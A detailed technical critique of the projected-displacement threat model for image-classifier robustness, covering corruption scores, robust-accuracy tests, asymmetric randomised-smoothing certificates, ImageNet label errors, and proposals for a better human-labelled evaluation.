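Researchers could settle the question by replacing each photograph with a plain grey or white image and scoring the change. If these blanks scored about as high as the class swaps, PD would mostly be detecting that the original was gone, rather than that another class had appeared.

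### Are severe corruptions safe?

Muthukumar and colleagues explain the high scores of severe weather and digital corruptions by saying that these corruptions "tend to remove most of the signal in the input". This is plausible for the worst cases, such as fog dense enough to hide a goldfinch, which might deserve a high score.

However, Muthukumar and colleagues also call common corruptions "known safe perturbations" because they preserve the true label, and the test depends on their doing so. If people can still see the goldfinch through the fog, PD's high score is an error. If they can't, the foggy picture should not be in the safe group.

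The explanation also applies only to severity 5, but weather corruptions average 1.53 at severity 2, the second-mildest setting, which is unlikely to remove most of the signal. A picture with no visible object has no clear new class either, so a high score there would reflect lost content, which PD was not designed to detect.

This reasoning risks being circular, because no result could count against PD if a low score is taken as correctly identifying a safe corruption and a high score as evidence that the corruption was severe. Human labels for the corrupted images would provide an independent check.

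### Replacing the whole picture is too easy

A class swap changes the background, lighting and composition as well as the object. The test contains no edits that replace only the object, such as Tramèr and colleagues' pineapple edit, so it doesn't show whether PD can detect them.

It probably can't, because PD adds up movement over all the pixels. If we cut the lionfish swap into ten equal pieces, they contribute an average of only 0.33 each towards the training photograph that gave the full swap its score of 3.30. A single piece could score higher towards some other training photograph, but it would have to reach the threshold with far fewer pixels. The earlier estimate for the pineapple edit, about 0.29 at most, also supports this.

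In one example, Muthukumar and colleagues corrupt the background and the object separately. Corrupting only the background scores 1.4 on PD, and corrupting only the object scores 0.68. Neither corruption is a class swap, but a measure that is supposed to track the object's class should score the object corruption higher.

The paper proposes a variant, PD-S, that counts only the pixels inside the object's outline, which a segmentation network finds automatically. PD-S gives the background change a score of 0 and the object change a score of 1.78. The 1.78 is puzzling because the published formula should give the same PD and PD-S scores for a change entirely inside the outline. Either the change extended beyond the outline or the software scales the scores differently.

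PD-S could help with small edits if the outline is right, but it makes the problem with corruptions worse. Average scores at severity 5 rise to 3.60 for weather and 3.03 for digital changes, and blur also exceeds 1, at 1.11. On the lionfish, frost scores 2.40, almost as high as the class swap at 2.51.

### What the averages hide

A threat model has to permit or exclude each perturbation of each image, and an average score is a poor measure of how often it does so correctly. Suppose a corruption scores 0.5 on 80% of photographs and 2.5 on the other 20%. Its average is 0.9, which is below the threshold, but PD would wrongly exclude it for that 20%. Similarly, the class swaps could average 2 even if many of them score below 1.

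Scores vary a lot between photographs. Motion blur scores 0.43 on the lionfish but 1.30 on a photograph of a rose hip. The blur on the lionfish has a smaller ℓ∞ norm, but scaling it up to match the one on the rose hip would raise its score only to about 0.61. An ordinary blur on the rose hip therefore scores above the PD threshold, even though severe blur averages 0.63. Muthukumar and colleagues compare changes to the rose hip that all have the same norm, 240/255. Among these, the class swap scores 3.16, Gaussian noise 0.82 and increased saturation 0.38.

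The lionfish is also an unusually favourable example for digital corruptions. Its four digital scores average 0.98, less than half the full-sample average of 2.02.

Muthukumar and colleagues report no error rates for individual images. Readers could judge the threshold of 1 from the percentage of corrupted photographs that score above it and the percentage of class swaps that score at or below it. Plotting both percentages at every threshold would be better, because it would allow a fair comparison with DreamSim and the norms without relying on cut-offs set at half an average.

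Muthukumar and colleagues recommend storing enough photographs per class for every swap between training images of different classes to score above 1, and they report that 20 per class was enough on ImageNet. The 50 they used should then exclude all those swaps too. This indirect evidence is reassuring about whole-image swaps among training photographs, but the error rate for corruptions is still unknown. Muthukumar and colleagues chose 50 partly because it separated safe from unsafe perturbations on validation data, and the main test uses the validation set as well. The resulting bias is probably small because they tuned only one number.

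### The comparison with DreamSim

PD and DreamSim perform similarly in this test. Of the 30 combinations of category and severity, PD's average exceeds its threshold in 7 and DreamSim's in 9, with two more DreamSim averages at 0.25 after rounding. Both give weather high scores from severity 2 onwards. DreamSim also gives high scores to strong noise and blur, while PD penalizes digital changes more. For the lionfish, PD gives brightness a high score and DreamSim gives it a low one.

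This is a good result for such a simple method. PD needs no pre-trained networks or human judgements of similarity, and it is easier to use in attacks.

Whole-image swaps look completely different from the originals, so any reasonable similarity measure can detect them easily. PD could therefore match DreamSim here without tracking the true label as well. A useful baseline would be the ℓ2 distance between heavily shrunken photographs, which also discounts fine noise and needs no training data or network. If it did as well as PD, the unsafe directions would be adding little.

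Weather corruptions score high on both measures, but this doesn't confirm that weather changes the label. DreamSim was tuned to measure how alike pictures look, and a foggy photograph looks different from a clear one.

Muthukumar and colleagues suggest PD for tasks where even experts struggle to judge how similar two images are, but the test uses only everyday photographs. Medical images could be harder for PD. In a chest X-ray, a small spot may change the diagnosis, while a different exposure changes every pixel but not the diagnosis. PD might well give the exposure change the higher score.

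## Attacking ImageNet classifiers under direction-aware limits

A limit based on projected displacement (PD) restricts only movement towards photographs of other classes, so it can exclude some attacks that fool a classifier under a norm limit. Muthukumar and colleagues retested six robust ImageNet models under limits based on plain PD and two variants, one that adds information about the object's outline and one that adds information about the similarity of classes.

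### Counting only the object's pixels

PD-S marks the object's pixels with a mask a, and its score is

the largest value, over the chosen images x̃ of other classes, of max(⟨δ[a], u[a]⟩, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖₂),

where u is the direction from x to x̃, and [a] keeps only the entries inside the mask. The masks come from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network, which outlines whatever is at the centre of the photograph. Ignoring the background suits a test of whether classifiers resist misleading backgrounds, but if the goldfinch sits to one side, SAM may outline a leaf instead, and replacing the bird would then score 0.

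The formula divides by the distance between the whole photographs, so a change inside the mask should score the same as under plain PD. If both parts of the formula counted only masked pixels, and the mask contained a tenth of the squared difference between the photographs, the score would be ten times as high. The software may do something like this, because the published PD-S averages for corruptions are higher than the PD averages in every category.

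### Weighting directions by class similarity

The second variant, PD-W, multiplies the estimated boundary distance by a weight W(y, c) between 0 and 1, where y is the photograph's class and c is the class of the chosen image. Muthukumar and colleagues want confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of hound, to count as a greater threat than confusion between a hound and a fire truck.

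They measure how far apart two classes are in three ways: the average ℓ2 distance between their images, the average DreamSim distance, and the number of steps between them in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. For each class y, they rescale each measure so that the nearest class gets 0 and the furthest gets 1. The weight is the square of the smallest of the three values. For example, values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.25, which divides the estimated distance to the boundary by four and multiplies the score for that direction by four.

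Since no weight exceeds 1, PD-W cannot be lower than PD. The published PD-W scores for the lionfish are lower (for the class swap, 1.79 against 3.30) only because the paper multiplies them by a constant for readability.

However, the nearest class has a weight of exactly 0, so the formula divides by zero. Written as a limit on the perturbation, the condition becomes

⟨δ, u⟩ ≤ 0,

which forbids any movement towards the chosen images of that class, whatever the threshold. Even a barely visible brightening could break this rule. The three measures can each have a different nearest class, so several classes may be affected for one photograph. The published scores are finite, so the software must handle these zeros in some way that the formula leaves out.

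### Six models retested

Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, then projected each perturbation onto the PD set. The table shows the robust accuracy of RobustBench models, named by architecture, before and after projection.

| Model | ℓ∞ only | With PD | With PD-S | With PD-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
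| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

These figures are low because the ℓ∞ limit is four times the usual one. At 4/255, the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench had 62.12% robust accuracy in July 2026.

Muthukumar and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy under PD as a sign that PD removes unsafe perturbations. But a second limit unrelated to classes would also tend to raise measured accuracy, because adding any limit can only shrink the set of permitted perturbations, and exact robust accuracy cannot fall when that set shrinks.

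XCiT-L12 does better under PD than its ℓ∞ result suggests. It gains 13 points, more than any other model, but rises only from sixth place to fifth.

### A threshold of 16/255 or 1?

Muthukumar and colleagues cite the theorem about exact PD, which concerns a threshold of 1, as the reason for this test. But their notation uses the same number, 16/255 (about 0.063), for both the ℓ∞ limit and the PD threshold.

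The results fit only the smaller threshold, 0.063. An ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 24.3. If a chosen image is at the typical distance of 130, the estimated boundary is 65 away and the attack's score towards that image is at most 24.3/65, or 0.37. To score above 1, an attack would have to point almost straight at a chosen image less than 49 away. A threshold of 1 would therefore have left nearly every attack unchanged and could not have raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points. At a threshold of 0.063, the limit takes effect once about 17% of the attack's length points towards an image 130 away.

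This makes the test much narrower than the theorem suggests. With a PD threshold of 0.063, a perturbation can cover only about 3% of the distance to any chosen image. Of the 30 average corruption scores by category and severity, only those for noise and occlusion at severity 1 fall within the threshold. Even the mildest blur and compression exceed it on average.

Muthukumar and colleagues write that the permitted set covers quadrants I and IV of their corruption plots, where PD is at most 1. But the combined set cannot contain quadrant I, because the corruptions there score high on ℓ∞ or DreamSim. In the ℓ∞ plot, "high" means a norm above 0.5, about eight times the attack's limit. The test therefore does not measure whether the models withstand the large, safe changes that PD was designed to permit.

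### Attacks that ignore the new limit

AutoAttack searched for perturbations within the ℓ∞ limit without accounting for PD. When projection makes one of them harmless, a different permitted perturbation might still fool the model. The PD columns therefore give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, which may be loose.

Consider a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) in which neither value may exceed 1 in magnitude. Suppose PD also requires δ₁ to be at most 0.2, and the classifier makes a mistake whenever δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 1.1. An ℓ∞ attack might find (1, 0.5).

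| Method | Perturbation | Sum | Classifier fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ℓ∞ attack | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | Yes, but not permitted |
| Scaling to satisfy PD | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | No |
| Moving to the nearest permitted point | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | No |
| Attack designed for both limits | (0.2, 1) | 1.2 | Yes |

Either projection would count the classifier as robust here, although a permitted perturbation fools it.

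The paper recommends scaling when time or computing power is limited. Scaling can improve accuracy only by making the attack smaller, and PD determines only how much smaller for each photograph. Moving to the nearest point also changes the attack's direction, but subtracting movement along u can push some pixels past the ℓ∞ limit. An attack on the combined set would have to enforce both limits.

Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the threat model often give more accurate and more pessimistic results. RobustBench records such results alongside AutoAttack's. On its CIFAR-100 list, a later attack lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 42.67% to 42.66%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse, an add-on to the same network, lowered robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. The first comparison suggests that AutoAttack works very well for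 ordinary networks under the usual limits. PD changes the limit instead of the network, so neither comparison shows how large the error in robust accuracy is under PD.

An adapted attack could also exploit PD's null space, which covers about two thirds of all dimensions and where only the ℓ∞ limit would apply. If an attack's squared length were spread evenly over all dimensions, removing the components PD measures would leave about 82% of its length. Real attacks on robust models may lose more of their length, because they tend to contain broad patterns like those in photographs.

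A simple control would shrink every ℓ∞ attack by the same average amount that PD does, without using any unsafe directions. If accuracy rose as much as it does with PD, PD's choice of directions would explain none of the gain. Researchers could also show people the images that fooled a model only before projection. If PD removes unsafe perturbations, people should see a new class in these images more often than in those that still fool the model after projection.

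### Why the variants give similar results

Muthukumar and colleagues find it surprising that the three PD columns are similar. They conclude from the PD-W results that the models cannot distinguish distant classes, and from the PD-S results that attacks often concentrate on the object.

The PD-W column doesn't fit the definition well enough to support the first conclusion. At the same threshold, PD-W permits a subset of the perturbations PD permits, so exact robust accuracy can't be lower under PD-W than under PD. Yet the reported accuracy is a point lower for three of the six models. If the software had applied the zero weights as written, scaling would have cancelled any attack that moved towards a nearest-class image, and accuracy would probably have been much closer to that on unaltered photographs. Either the software defines the weights differently or it rescales the scores, so small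 differences between the PD and PD-W columns mean little.

Even without this problem, the three limits could give similar results just because they shrink the attacks by similar amounts. Both conclusions are easy to test directly. For PD-W, researchers could record which wrong class each model predicts and how far that class is from the true class in WordNet. For PD-S, they could compare the share of the attack's squared length inside the mask with the share of the image that the mask covers.

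### Certificates with uneven noise

Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks. Randomised smoothing, a certification method that uses noisy copies of an image, can also allow more change in some pixels than in others.

In the standard version, every value receives independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation λ. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get class A, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

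λΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and λ = 1, the certified radius is 1.28.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, multiply the noise in value i by its own factor σᵢ. Their method, UCAN, gets its guarantee by a change of units. Dividing each value by its σᵢ makes the noise even again, so the standard guarantee applies, and converting back gives

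√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) ≤ λΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified region is now an ellipsoid, longer along the noisier values. For an image of two values with factors 0.5 and 2, and with p = 0.9 and λ = 1 as before, the first value can change by up to 0.64 on its own and the second by up to 2.56. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is the shorter length, 0.64. Hong and colleagues also report a measure of size based on the geometric mean of the axes, which is 1.28 here. It describes the region's volume and does not guarantee robustness in every direction.

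UCAN can take the factors from a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre, learn one set for a whole dataset, or use a small network to choose them for each image. The last option gave the best results. The table gives ImageNet results for this option, for even noise, and for *ANCER*, an earlier method that also shapes the region for each image. Each figure is the share of images that a method classified correctly and certified to at least the given size.

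| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| *ANCER* | 66% | 62% | 44% | 32% | – |
| UCAN, guaranteed radius | 62% | 58% | 50% | 43% | 38% |
| UCAN, overall size | 66% | 62% | 54% | 47% | 42% |

UCAN does best at large sizes. At 0.5 and 1, its guaranteed radius is slightly behind *ANCER*'s. The test used only 500 images, so differences of about four points could be due to chance. Certification takes about 27 seconds per photograph because the classifier has to label 100,000 noisy copies. Choosing the noise adds about a third of a second.

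These percentages aren't directly comparable with RobustBench's 62.12%. That figure is an upper bound from attacks whose ℓ2 norm can reach 6.1, well beyond the largest radius in the table.

### Noise chosen from the original image

UCAN's best results depend on an assumption that limits their practical value. The network sets the noise based on the unaltered image, and the proof keeps those settings fixed for every perturbation. A classifier under attack receives only the altered image, so it would set its noise based on that image, and the theorem does not cover this case.

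Hong and colleagues argue that a certificate always concerns one clean image, so its noise may depend on that image. The theorem is then valid for a classifier with those noise settings fixed, but a user who receives an altered image can't work out from this argument which settings to use.

The network can also shift the average of the noise by adding a fixed pattern μ(x) to the image. In an extreme case, it could recognise a goldfinch and add a pattern so strong that the classifier always returned "goldfinch". The certified region would be large if that pattern stayed fixed, but an attacker who made the network mistake the bird for a ship would cause it to add the ship pattern instead, and the certificate would offer no protection. Hong and colleagues found that their network produces large shifts, which they say compensate for the strong noise. This doesn't show that the shifts encode the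 answer. Attacking a version that chooses its noise from the altered image would show how much robustness remains.

Sun and colleagues avoid this gap by keeping the noise level constant around each input. Fixed patterns and dataset-wide factors also avoid it, but they increased the guaranteed radius much less. On ImageNet, the dataset-wide version also found no consistent area that needed less noise, probably because objects appear in different places from image to image.

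### Regions that follow the model

The size of a UCAN region depends on how often the model gives the same answer under noise, and its shape depends on where the model tolerates more noise, as learned in training. True labels guide the training and determine which answers count as correct, but no step checks whether the true label changes inside the region. *ANCER* likewise illustrates its regions by plotting them over a classifier's confidence around a CIFAR-10 image.

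On ImageNet, the certified regions are probably safe anyway because they are small. With UCAN's default settings, no factor exceeds 1, and certification with 100,000 noisy copies cannot reach beyond about 3.8 standard deviations, so every certified perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 3.8. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people did not choose the attacker's intended class noticeably often until the norm reached about 9.

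Larger regions would need to account for unsafe directions. UCAN's theorem also covers noise correlated between pixels, so in principle the region could be narrower towards images of other classes. But a full correlation matrix for an ImageNet photograph has about 22.7 billion entries, and Hong and colleagues use independent noise. An ellipsoid is also symmetric, so narrowing it towards a ship photograph would equally restrict movement directly away from the ship, which PD does not restrict.

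## Uncertain labels and unchecked corruptions on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests of projected displacement (PD) assume that photographs with different labels show different classes, and that common corruptions leave the true label unchanged. Audits have found that many ImageNet photographs fit several classes or have the wrong label. Muthukumar and colleagues did not ask people to label the corrupted photographs, and other experiments suggest that a corruption can preserve one label and destroy another.

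### Wrong and incomplete labels

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed its class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that the workers saw only one proposed label. A wrong label can look plausible when there are no alternatives. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill". A label can also be correct but arbitrary. If a picture shows a desk, a laptop and a mouse, its label usually depends on which word the search used.

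Several teams have since relabelled some or all of the 50,000 validation photographs. Beyer and colleagues asked five crowd workers about each of the 24,889 photographs where at least one of their models disagreed with the original label. The workers' answers left 3,163 photographs with no label. About 29% of the relabelled photographs showed several classes, or an object with two synonymous class names.

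Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, used trained labellers instead of crowd workers. Three labellers reviewed every class that 72 models had predicted for 20,000 validation photographs. Of these photographs, 18.2% had more than one correct label, and those had 2.3 on average.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels in the ImageNet validation set and asked five workers to check each one. They report 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the set. But this total includes 597 photographs whose original label is right but incomplete, and 598 on which the workers reached no majority. The original label was clearly wrong for the other 1,721, or 3.4% of the set. The true share of wrong labels is probably higher, since nobody checked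 the labels the algorithm didn't flag.

The newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole validation set. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object they noticed and labeled it with every class that applied.

| What the annotators saw | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
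| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 12% wrong labels. Only 57.4% of the photographs have a single true label that the dataset records correctly.

The share of photographs with several classes depends partly on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but they zoomed in on things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The final rule covers only objects that stand out on first viewing. Even so, the audit found several classes in 33.3% of photographs, far more than any earlier audit.

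Auditors also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier audits and found that more than one audit had covered 57.2% of the validation photographs, but all the audits gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set.

### Classes that people cannot tell apart

Some ImageNet classes are effectively duplicates. Beyer and colleagues list "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". Kisel and colleagues found 151 problematic classes and sorted them into 48 groups. Some of these classes contain others, such as "tusker", which includes both kinds of elephant. Others name a part of something, such as the space bar of a keyboard, or name things that nearly always appear together, such as sea anemones and anemone fish.

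Other classes differ in ways that only experts can see. Kisel and colleagues asked a specialist to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original label was correct for 68% of the "mink" photographs, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Each class has 50 validation photographs, so only one of those labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that animal.

Most of the errors in these classes involve domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. They appear in 80% of the "black-footed ferret" photographs and 40% of the "polecat" ones. If we swap a random photograph from one class for a random one from the other, there is a 32% chance that both show a domestic ferret, but the test would still count the swap as label-changing.

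### When a different label is not a different class

The definitions of safe and unsafe perturbations give each image one true label, but some photographs have several. We can write L(x) for the set of ImageNet classes that people see in an image x. A perturbation δ clearly preserves the label if L(x + δ) = L(x), and clearly changes it if the two sets have no class in common. If the sets overlap only partly, the original label may or may not still apply.

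If two photographs each show a laptop on a desk, but ImageNet labels one "desk" and the other "laptop", PD treats the difference between them as unsafe, even though people see both objects in each photograph.

This hardly affects the average score of random class swaps. Shankar and colleagues' figures imply about 0.24 extra correct labels per photograph, spread over 999 other classes. A random photograph with a different label therefore shows the original class only about once in 4,000 swaps, so almost all whole-image swaps are unsafe.

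The estimated unsafe directions are more vulnerable, because PD takes the highest score over 49,950 stored photographs. If training photographs have extra labels as often as validation ones, then on average about 12 of the stored photographs also show the test photograph's class despite having another label. The number varies greatly between classes. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of "desktop computer" photographs, so about 43 of the 50 stored for that class would probably show one. For a test photograph labelled "monitor", PD would treat the directions towards all of these photographs as unsafe.

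Exact copies cause a different problem, because the distance between two identical images is zero and the direction between them is undefined. Kisel and colleagues confirm that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, always under a different label. Yang and colleagues had found a few such pairs in Restricted ImageNet. PD stores about 4% of the training photographs, so it might hold copies of roughly 30 of the 797.

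Near-copies can distort scores too. One pair of nearly identical pictures is labeled "computer mouse" in the validation set and "mousetrap" in the training set. If two such pictures are 4 apart in ℓ2 norm, PD places the class boundary only 2 away. A perturbation of norm 4 in that direction may be barely visible, yet it scores 2, as much as an average class swap.

Incomplete labels also affect measured robustness. If an attack changes a classifier's answer from "desk" to "laptop" and the picture still shows both, the change counts as a failure when robust accuracy is computed. A fairer rule would accept any answer in L(x), as long as the perturbation leaves that set unchanged.

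Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a strong model made on 20,000 unaltered photographs. There were 676, even after allowing for the extra labels from Shankar's audit. In 298 of these (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was faulty. The share may be quite different under attack, since an attack pushes the model towards wrong answers.

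High accuracy on ImageNet can reflect how the images were labelled. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label for 29.9% of "desktop computer" photographs. Two leading models matched it for 71.1%, apparently because they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's makers tended to record.

One of Shankar's examples is a wedding photograph labelled "picket fence", with the couple in front and the fence in the background. PD-S, the variant of PD that counts only the object's pixels, could easily outline the wrong object in this image.

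### What people recognise in degraded photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people on twelve kinds of image degradation, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. In each experiment, three to six people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, car or bottle. Across 82,880 trials, people did about as well as three standard networks with changes of colour, slightly better with low contrast, and much better with noise and blur.

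The strongest degradations remove nearly all of the visible detail in an image. At 1% contrast, for example, all pixel values lie between 0.495 and 0.505. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), estimated the levels of noise and contrast at which people's accuracy falls to 50%. Guessing would give about 6%, so people still recognise many pictures at those levels. But the result also means that strong enough noise or loss of contrast can make the labelled object unrecognisable, at least at a glance.

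A network may still classify a picture that people cannot recognize. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of degradation consistently classified images degraded in that way better than people did. Such a network's success therefore does not show that the degradation is safe.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set out to measure how much image degradation people tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". For each of eight transformations, five people labelled each of 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs and the unaltered versions.

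Hu and colleagues measured the strength of a change as

Δ = 1 − VIF(x, x + δ),

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard score of image quality, equal to 1 for a perfect copy. They set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They then looked for the value of Δ at which people's accuracy drops significantly. They also looked for the point at which answers on the altered picture start to differ from answers on the original more often than they do after a minimal change.

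| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness.)

These limits suggest that the image-quality score has the same weakness as a norm. A change of 0.7 is within people's tolerance for blur but well beyond it for colour jitter. A single limit low enough for colour jitter would exclude about half the tolerable range for blur.

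The contrast result also shows why average accuracy can mislead. Overall accuracy stayed steady up to 0.77, but individual answers began to change at 0.28. Some answers must have changed from wrong to right while others changed from right to wrong, leaving the average about the same.

Hu and colleagues compared their limits with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stay within the range that people tolerated, but its brightness changes exceed it. This casts doubt on PD's high scores for frost, since people could still tell whether a frosted picture showed a car. A high score for extreme brightness may sometimes be justified.

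The evidence comes only from an easy question, which people can answer correctly half the time by guessing. The limits also describe groups of photographs, and a group can show no significant drop even if a few of its pictures have become unreadable. The same severity level can be safe for one photograph and not for another because, as Hu and colleagues note, brightening can reveal an object in a dark picture but hide one in a bright picture.

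The accuracy limit also depends on image size. On the tiny CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, far below the ImageNet figures.

### Safe for a car but not for a taxi

ImageNet has separate classes for different kinds of car, such as minivans, sports cars and taxis, so a corruption can leave it obvious that a picture shows a car while destroying the evidence for its label.

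Vasudevan and colleagues describe a yellow car that a model had classified as a taxi. Only the car's colour suggested this. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, found the same car model and licence plate design, and concluded that the classification was right. A colour change or moderate blur could remove the evidence for a taxi, although everyone would still see a car.

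Volkov and colleagues marked objects that people can identify only by reading writing in the picture. Among photographs with a single class, 284 have only this mark. If blur makes the writing illegible, the image no longer supports its label, even if the object's shape is still clear.

Animals are a larger group, with 410 ImageNet classes, including 118 breeds of dog. Geirhos and colleagues merged the breeds into one category because people naturally say "dog" rather than "German shepherd", so we can't tell from their results whether people can still recognise the breed through noise or blur. Fine details are likely to disappear first. European polecats, for instance, differ from domestic ferrets mainly in their darker fur, white face mask and heavier build.

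Some of these photographs are hard to label even without corruption. In Kisel's study, a specialist could not identify the animal in 30% of the "mink" photographs because it was too far away or its distinctive features were hidden. In Shankar's study, five trained people labelled 2,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet and a newer copy of it. All five mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

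Whether a corruption is safe therefore depends on the list of classes as well as the picture. Heavy blur on a photograph of a terrier may be safe with Geirhos's 16 categories, but with ImageNet's 1,000 it may be unsafe or make the photograph unreadable. PD's average corruption scores combine results for dogs, cars and container ships, so we can't tell from them where the assumption of safety fails.

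### The cost of asking people

Muthukumar and colleagues' corruption test used 750,000 altered images. Shankar's labellers took a median of 36 hours to label 2,000 photographs, or about 65 seconds each. At that speed, one person would need around 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work, to give every altered image five labels.

Shankar's labellers also needed extensive training. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible to ask untrained people to choose among all 1,000 classes. It instead gave them a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 photographs.

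A short list of candidate labels makes the task manageable but can leave out the right one. Beyer and colleagues drew theirs from the predictions of six models, which covered 97.1% of the labels experts had chosen for a sample of 256 photographs. This would probably work less well for corrupted photographs, because the corruption can make the models' predictions wrong. Basing the list on the unaltered photograph would avoid that problem but miss any new class the corruption introduces.

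Models can do some of the labelling, but people still need to check their labels. Judged against the corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a valid class for 77.6% of unaltered photographs, though newer models may do better. In an earlier comparison that Volkov and colleagues cite, when annotators reconsidered difficult photographs on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either does alone.

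### Designing an adequate test

A good test needs small edits that change the label and large changes that preserve it, all made to the same photographs. Volkov's relabelled dataset, ReImageNet (2026), is a useful starting point. It contains 28,685 photographs, each with one ImageNet class and a matching label, and it has boxes marking where the objects are. It has no altered versions of the photographs, so researchers would have to make them, and the annotators are still checking some of the labels.

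For the unsafe group, an artist or an image-editing model could replace only the object, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the goldfinch and the pineapple. Every pixel outside the edited area should match the original, so that the perturbation there is zero. Intermediate versions between the original and each edited image would help find the smallest edit that changes the label.

The safe group should include noise, blur, fog and brightness changes at several strengths, as well as new backgrounds behind an unchanged object. For each photograph, at least one safe change should have a larger norm than the unsafe edit. A norm limit would then fail on every photograph, so a method could succeed only by using something other than size.

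Several people should label each altered picture, without a time limit and without seeing the original. They could choose from the original class, the intended new class, classes closely related to either, "something else" and "cannot tell". Under Tramèr and colleagues' rule that more than 70% must agree, at least four of five people would have to choose the same class. Pictures that fail this test count as neither label-preserving nor label-changing, and researchers should report how many there are for each corruption.

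A study of 500 photographs, each with ten candidate safe changes and one unsafe edit, would need 27,500 labels if five people labeled each altered picture. At 65 seconds per label, this would take about 500 hours. If a method made errors on 10% of the photographs, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Reporting results separately for dogs, other animals and objects, as Shankar and colleagues recommend for accuracy scores, would require a larger sample to get the same precision in each group.

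The scores should be compared image by image. Suppose a threat function gives these results for two photographs.

| | Safe change | Unsafe edit |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Photograph B | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.45 |

The averages fall on either side of 1, and the unsafe edit scores higher on both photographs. But a threshold of 1 permits the unsafe edit of A and excludes the safe change to B. No other threshold separates safe from unsafe changes on both photographs, because the safe change to B scores higher than the unsafe edit of A. A test should therefore report error rates as well as whether it ranks the two changes correctly within each photograph.
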